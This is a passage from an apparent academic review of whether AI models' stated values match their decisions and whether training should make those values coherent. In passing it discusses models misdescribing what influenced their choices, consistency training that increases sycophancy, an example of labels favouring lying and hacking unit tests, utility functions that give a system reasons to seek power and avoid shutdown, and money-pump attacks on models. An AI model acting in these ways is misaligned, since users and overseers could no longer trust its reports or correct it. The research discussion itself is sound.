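Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability p that the condition is present is 0.3, the expected penalties are 0.7 for diagnosing it, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the decision maker should defer. If p is 0.6, they are 0.4, 2.4 and 0.5, so she should diagnose the condition. The researchers inferred the penalties that best fit a model's probabilities and decisions, and also asked the model what penalties it used. The table shows how many decisions each set of penalties matched.

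| Model | Costs the model reported in general | Costs it reported for specific cases | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. A high match can also be uninformative, because models sometimes deferred almost every time, and a very low cost of deferral fits that pattern even if costs played no part in the decisions. The low scores for reported costs are stronger evidence, because accurate reports of how a model decides should have matched its decisions better. Llama is an exception, since its reported costs for specific cases matched its decisions almost as well as the inferred costs did.

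The inferred costs also changed with the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues added the true probability to the prompt, models acted as if deferring had become more costly. Ideally, this information would have changed only the models' beliefs about the patient. The inferred costs may therefore reflect a model's response to one kind of prompt more than a lasting preference.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found a similar mismatch between the reasons models gave and the choices they made. The models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four features, and named the feature that mattered most. A drug might be more effective but less safe than its rival. The researchers used each model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each feature. These weights predicted 80.4% of new choices, but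 the model named the feature they identified as most influential only 61.0% of the time.

Some of these mismatches occurred when two features were almost equally important. In the quarter of cases where the top two features were closest, the model's answer disagreed with its choices 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. To test which feature mattered, Freedman and Toni took 314 mismatches and removed one feature at a time. Removing the feature inferred from the model's choices changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. Some choices would have changed anyway, because the models' answers also varied with the order of the options and from run to run, but the difference is still good evidence that the models were often wrong about what had influenced them.

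Predictions from stated preferences can also fail in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict outcomes in the final round of several games, when models had no later round to plan for. The most consistent errors were about the model's own payoff, while errors about a partner's payoff or the environment varied by game and model.

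### What a gap between word and deed is

These experiments found two kinds of gap. In one, found by Yamin and colleagues and by Freedman and Toni, models misdescribed themselves. "Safety mattered most to my choice" is a descriptive claim about the speaker, and it is false if something else mattered more. Cognitivists and expressivists can agree about this, because expressivists also accept that reports of attitudes are true or false. A person makes the same kind of mistake if she sincerely says she chose a flat for its light when she chose it for the address.

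Zhou and Ackerman's result is different. Suppose a model says that saving a thousand people is better than saving one, but writes equally good essays for both. Its essays do not contradict its judgment, because they are about something else and do not say which outcome is better. A cognitivist can compare the model to someone who believes she ought to exercise but stays on the sofa. Philosophers call this weakness of will. It may be irrational, but her judgments are consistent.

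However, weakness of will usually involves temptation, and it is unclear what would tempt a model to write a worse essay. If it disliked effort, a sentence asking for more effort should not have changed its behaviour so easily. A simpler explanation, open to a cognitivist, is that the model may believe that saving more people is better without wanting to save them, as Hume's view of belief and motivation allows. It would then resemble the amoralist more than the weak-willed person.

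An expressivist who thinks that value judgments are motivating attitudes cannot say this. If the model has no tendency to promote the outcome it calls better, she has to conclude that it never judged the outcome better. The model would be using "better" in inverted commas, as Hare said the amoralist uses "wrong". She could avoid this conclusion if the model disbelieved the promise or if helpfulness outweighed the attitude, since a real attitude need not affect behaviour in either case. The experiment does not settle whether either explanation is true, which is a serious limitation.

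An expressivist might also ask how many kinds of behaviour an attitude has to influence. Models act on their rankings when they give advice and choose tasks, but apparently not when they write essays. Freedman and Toni discuss a related view of belief, on which to have a belief is to show a stable pattern in outward behaviour. They conclude that their models have beliefs only in a weak sense, limited to particular decisions. The expressivist could say the same about preferences, and the different behaviour in essays would then show that the models' preferences are narrow. This seems more accurate than calling the preferences either fully real or absent, but it means that we can infer little from a survey answer about behaviour in other settings.

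Better experiments could separate some of these explanations. If researchers really donated money when a model's entry won, and gave the model good evidence of earlier donations, disbelief would be less likely to explain a lack of effort. Testing models with different amounts of helpfulness training would show whether that training suppresses preferences. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports that one model's fitted task preferences were stable between runs (correlation 0.94) and could be predicted from its activations. If changing those activations altered both the model's choices and its effort, that would be evidence that a single internal state influences both.

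No experiment of this kind can decide between cognitivism and expressivism. If preferred outcomes had improved the essays, cognitivists could have said that the model had a desire as well as a belief. Expressivists can explain the lack of improvement by saying that the model only repeated what people value. The choice of theory still affects what incoherent answers mean. Suppose a model's answers about which outcomes are better form a cycle, and it acts on none of them. If the answers express beliefs, and "better" is transitive, at least one of those beliefs is false. If value judgments are motivating attitudes and the model has no such attitudes, nothing conflicts and the cycle is only a pattern in what the model says.

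## Whether AI values should be made more coherent

Even if a cycle is only a pattern in a model's output, it can matter to people who take the model's advice. Some researchers therefore want to train models to be more coherent. Critics reply that coherence is a good standard for factual answers but could do harm as a standard for values.

### Trust and exploitation

Ajayi and colleagues argue that people can trust an autonomous agent only if its values are both reasonable and coherent. Reasonable values fall within the range that a pluralistic society can accept. Coherent values fit together, so the agent's choice in one case helps predict its choice in another. Without coherence, a developer could approve everything a model did in testing and still not know what it would do in a situation the tests left out. Ajayi and colleagues hope that their ladders, which improve an option in steps,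 will eventually supply a reward for training more coherent models.

Coherence helps with trust mainly by making prediction much easier, because people can extrapolate from a few choices to many. If a model ranks 500 outcomes completely and transitively, with no ties, its choices between the 499 pairs of neighbours in the ranking determine its choices for all 124,750 pairs. If its preferences can form cycles, we have to ask about every pair. But incoherent preferences can still be predictable, since anyone who has seen the traveller's three cyclic choices among holidays can predict what she will choose. And people can't predict a coherent model's choices if they don't know its ranking.

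The other practical argument is that incoherent models are open to exploitation. Andrews cites work by Chadwick and colleagues (2025) on using Dutch books and money pumps against language models. This threat is more realistic for models than for people, because an attacker can question one copy of a model thousands of times to find a cycle in its preferences, then exploit that cycle in a copy that manages someone's money. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions an argument that competitive markets drive out traders who run money pumps, but competition would not protect a model that deals with only one trader.

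### Penalties that need no right answers

Andrews proposes using representation theorems to evaluate models and, if it helps, to train them. A developer generates choice problems, such as budgets to spend at different prices, and calculates a penalty based on how far the model's answers are from fitting any utility function, without having to decide which answers are right. The penalty is 1 minus Afriat's efficiency index for budget choices and the sure loss for incoherent credences.

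A further penalty covers beliefs and preferences together. The model divides its money between tickets that pay out in different circumstances, such as rain or no rain, and is penalized if no single set of probabilities and single utility function with diminishing returns could together explain all its purchases. For example, if rain tickets become more expensive relative to the others, the model should not buy more rain tickets and fewer of the others.

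Andrews warns that a model with no coherence violations has "some well-defined prior and utility function but both could be terrible". A model whose utility function favored human suffering could pass every test, and might do more damage than an incoherent model because its actions would not work against each other. He therefore wants developers to use the coherence penalties alongside human feedback and other training signals.

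A model could also avoid the budget penalty while ignoring what the goods are. If it always spends half its money on each of two goods, its purchases are perfectly coherent, because they maximize the product of the two quantities. But it would split its money the same way if one good were food and the other poison.

The choice of conditions also matters, because full expected utility theory rules out ambiguity aversion (a preference for known risks over unknown ones), which some people might want a cautious system to have. Andrews did not train a model with these penalties, so it is not yet known whether they would improve choices outside artificial problems.

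### Training on "A is better than B"

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a much simpler constraint and did train models with it. They wanted to label which of two responses to a user was more helpful and harmless without asking people. Their method searches for a set of true-or-false labels with a high score:

U = αP − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between them. For these comparisons, the constraint is that "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". Wen and colleagues illustrate it with four claims:

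1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating on automatic checks of software) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The constraint rules out labelling claims 1 and 2 both true, but it allows a set of labels that favours lying and cheating throughout. P, not the constraint, favours honesty and correct code, because labels that favour them fit the model's existing idea of harmlessness.

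In this example, Wen and colleagues also require each pair of labels to differ, so claims 1 and 2 cannot both be false. This is stricter than avoiding contradiction, because both claims would be false if the two options were equally harmless or if neither could be ranked above the other. But the constraint applies only to pairs of options, so it does not rule out cycles among three or more.

After training on these labels, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the majority of four human raters on 68.0% of new comparisons, compared with 65.5% after training on labels from human annotators. Without the constraint, the search almost always gave every claim the same label. The constraint was therefore essential, but mainly because it prevented this useless solution. Wen and colleagues attribute their results mostly to P.

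They also trained an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, using a version of the method to decide which responses to reward. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

The method can only find standards that a model has already learned. It did no better than guessing when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that improving coherence works when the original model already closely approximates the source of the right answers. Consistent labels can also be wrong. In another of Wen and colleagues' tasks, people guessed which of two blog posts a man had written, and their labels were perfectly consistent but only about 60% correct.

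These experiments measured how good the labels and responses were. They did not test whether the trained assistant's own preferences were more coherent.

### Other kinds of consistency training

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a general form for constraints of this kind. A developer chooses a relation R between questions and a relation S that must hold between the answers. A function φ equals −1 if the questions stand in relation R but the answers do not stand in relation S, and 0 otherwise. One way to train the model is to maximize:

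L + λ × (average φ)

L measures how well the model meets its ordinary training goals, and λ sets the weight on consistency. L is needed because a model that gave the same answer to every question would satisfy many consistency constraints.

Their main example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. R relates two versions of a question that differ only in the preference the user reveals, and S requires the two answers to mean the same thing. But a model can satisfy S by giving the flattering answer both times. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training has increased sycophancy in some controlled experiments.

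*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), by a different group led by the same first author, rewarded models when their descriptions of themselves matched their behaviour, and allowed training to change either one. When another AI model used these descriptions to predict refusals, its score rose from 36% to 92%. Matching descriptions to behaviour addresses the trust argument more directly than a complete ranking would. A user can rely on a model that accurately states which requests it will refuse, even if it doesn't rank one charity above another.

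### Whether truths about value fit together

The philosopher Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that coherence may be a poor guide to values even if it is a good guide to facts. He starts from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that true things are connected in a web and lies do not fit into it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Truths about the world are consistent and support one another. If New York is east of San Francisco, then San Francisco is west of New York.
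2. A model can therefore use some truths to recover others that are missing from its training data.
3. It can also correct errors, as a detective can expose lying witnesses when their story clashes with facts she has established.
4. Truths about value may not fit together like this. There may be several distinct values that conflict and have no common scale.
5. A conflict between two value judgments is therefore not always a sign that one is mistaken.
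6. So a model that removes such conflicts to make its judgments consistent may end up with a distorted picture of value.

Step 5 relies on Williams's view that an unmet duty can persist as regret after a conflict. Queloz illustrates step 6 by criticizing a project that extracted moral requirements from a language model and then filtered them for consistency.

Some evidence supports the first half of the argument. Andrews cites research by Paleka and colleagues, which found that more consistent forecasts tend to be more accurate. Researchers can check a forecast about rain against the weather, but they have no similar check for whether liberty matters more than equality.

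Queloz's argument is weakest where it moves from conflicting values to inconsistent truths. "Honesty is a reason to tell her" and "Kindness is a reason not to tell her" can both be true. Queloz describes conflicts in this form, with one value supporting an action and another opposing it. He also discusses Kaleido, a model that lists the values relevant to a situation and estimates whether each supports or opposes the action. A developer could train such a model to list the same values however a user words the question, without erasing the conflict between them. Consistency training is more likely to erase a conflict if the model can answer only "yes" or "no" to "Should I tell her?"

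Wen and colleagues' results also suggest that some value judgments fit together well enough to be useful. Their method predicts each judgment from the others, and Queloz expects this kind of inference to be difficult. But he claims only that truths about value are partly unsystematic, and rating chatbot responses is probably easier than weighing liberty against equality.

Queloz's best reply is that listing both considerations does not settle which should prevail. He thinks the person who has to act must make that judgment. Someone choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting may know every relevant consideration and still have to discover which matters most to her. This is persuasive for personal decisions, but less so for a hospital or court, which has to treat similar cases alike whoever is deciding.

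### Leaving some options unranked

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to complete rankings. They imagine someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. If she has a preferential gap between them, meaning that she neither prefers one nor is indifferent, no utility function can represent her preferences.

They give two reasons for building AI systems that leave such options unranked. One is faithfulness to what people want, since a system with a complete ranking of careers or forms of government might steer people toward its top-ranked option before they have made up their own minds. The other is safety, since many utility functions would give a capable system reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown.

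Giving a system a separate goal for each task does not remove the problem. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for completing a crossword and 6 for completing a tax return, and tries to maximize its total. It then has an incentive to persuade its user to ask for crosswords. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the assistant should rank all the outcomes of any given sequence of tasks but have no preference between different sequences. It would still try to do the tax return well, but would have no reason to avoid being given one. They admit it is unclear how to build such an assistant at scale.

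A defender of complete rankings can reply that gaps in a ranking have drawbacks. Thornley's policy protects an agent with gaps only if the agent remembers what it has turned down, and a model that keeps no record of earlier conversations cannot follow the policy from one conversation to the next. This limitation is at least as good a reason to give the model a memory, or to limit what it can trade, as it is to fill every gap.

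### Several users and several rankings

A model may also need more than one ranking because its users disagree. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers and Manzini say that moral pluralism "demands a new standard" for AI systems used around the world. According to Wasson and colleagues, the three think a model with many users should hold several sets of moral commitments in parallel rather than a single consistent set.

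It would be better to keep one ranking for each user or role than to choose a ranking at random for each question. If a model gave a user utilitarian advice about her first decision and Kantian advice about her second, she might be unable to follow a sensible plan. Andrews's penalties allow a different ranking for each role, because he tests coherence only within a role.

Disagreement between users also excuses only some incoherence. It could explain low ladder scores on religion and personal freedom, as Ajayi and colleagues suggest, but only if people disagree about which version of an option is better. If a model switches between transitive rankings that agree on this, that should not produce a dip.

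These objections apply to some requirements of coherence and not to others.

| Requirement | Example of a violation | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer whatever the wording or order | Grok reversing its view of the squirrel and the bake sale | Someone must decide which changes are irrelevant |
| No cycles | The traveller's preferences among holidays | Some philosophers doubt that "better than" is transitive |
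| A ranking of every pair | Declining to rank two ways of life | Some values may have no common scale |
| One ranking for all users | Giving a pacifist and a soldier different advice | Users have different moral commitments |

Few people object to the first requirement. Wasson and colleagues leave moral experts to decide whether a model's ranking should change with the severity of the acts, but they call changes caused by presentation order "more objectively undesirable". Even Queloz finds it hard to accept an assertion from someone who denies it later in the same conversation, and quotes Williams's remark that beliefs which change too often are more like "propositional moods". Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, treat pluralism as a reason to test consistency. They argue that if reasonable disagreement rules out a definitive moral answer key, researchers should assess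 whether models' reasoning is reasonable and consistent.

Developers still have to decide which changes to a question are irrelevant. If a user asks whether a vaccine is safe and adds that she hopes it isn't, the answer should stay the same. If she asks whether to move closer to her parents and adds that family matters most to her, good advice may change. The sycophancy constraint would penalize a changed answer in both cases unless the developer excluded the second kind of question. This is Broome's problem about which differences can justify a preference, and no formula for consistency solves it.

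Training can also impose the stronger requirements by accident. A model that must always answer "A" or "B" never gets credit for saying that neither is better, and may learn to rank options that its users would leave unranked. Developers can avoid this by accepting "equal" and "neither" as separate answers and penalizing a model only when its answer changes for no good reason.
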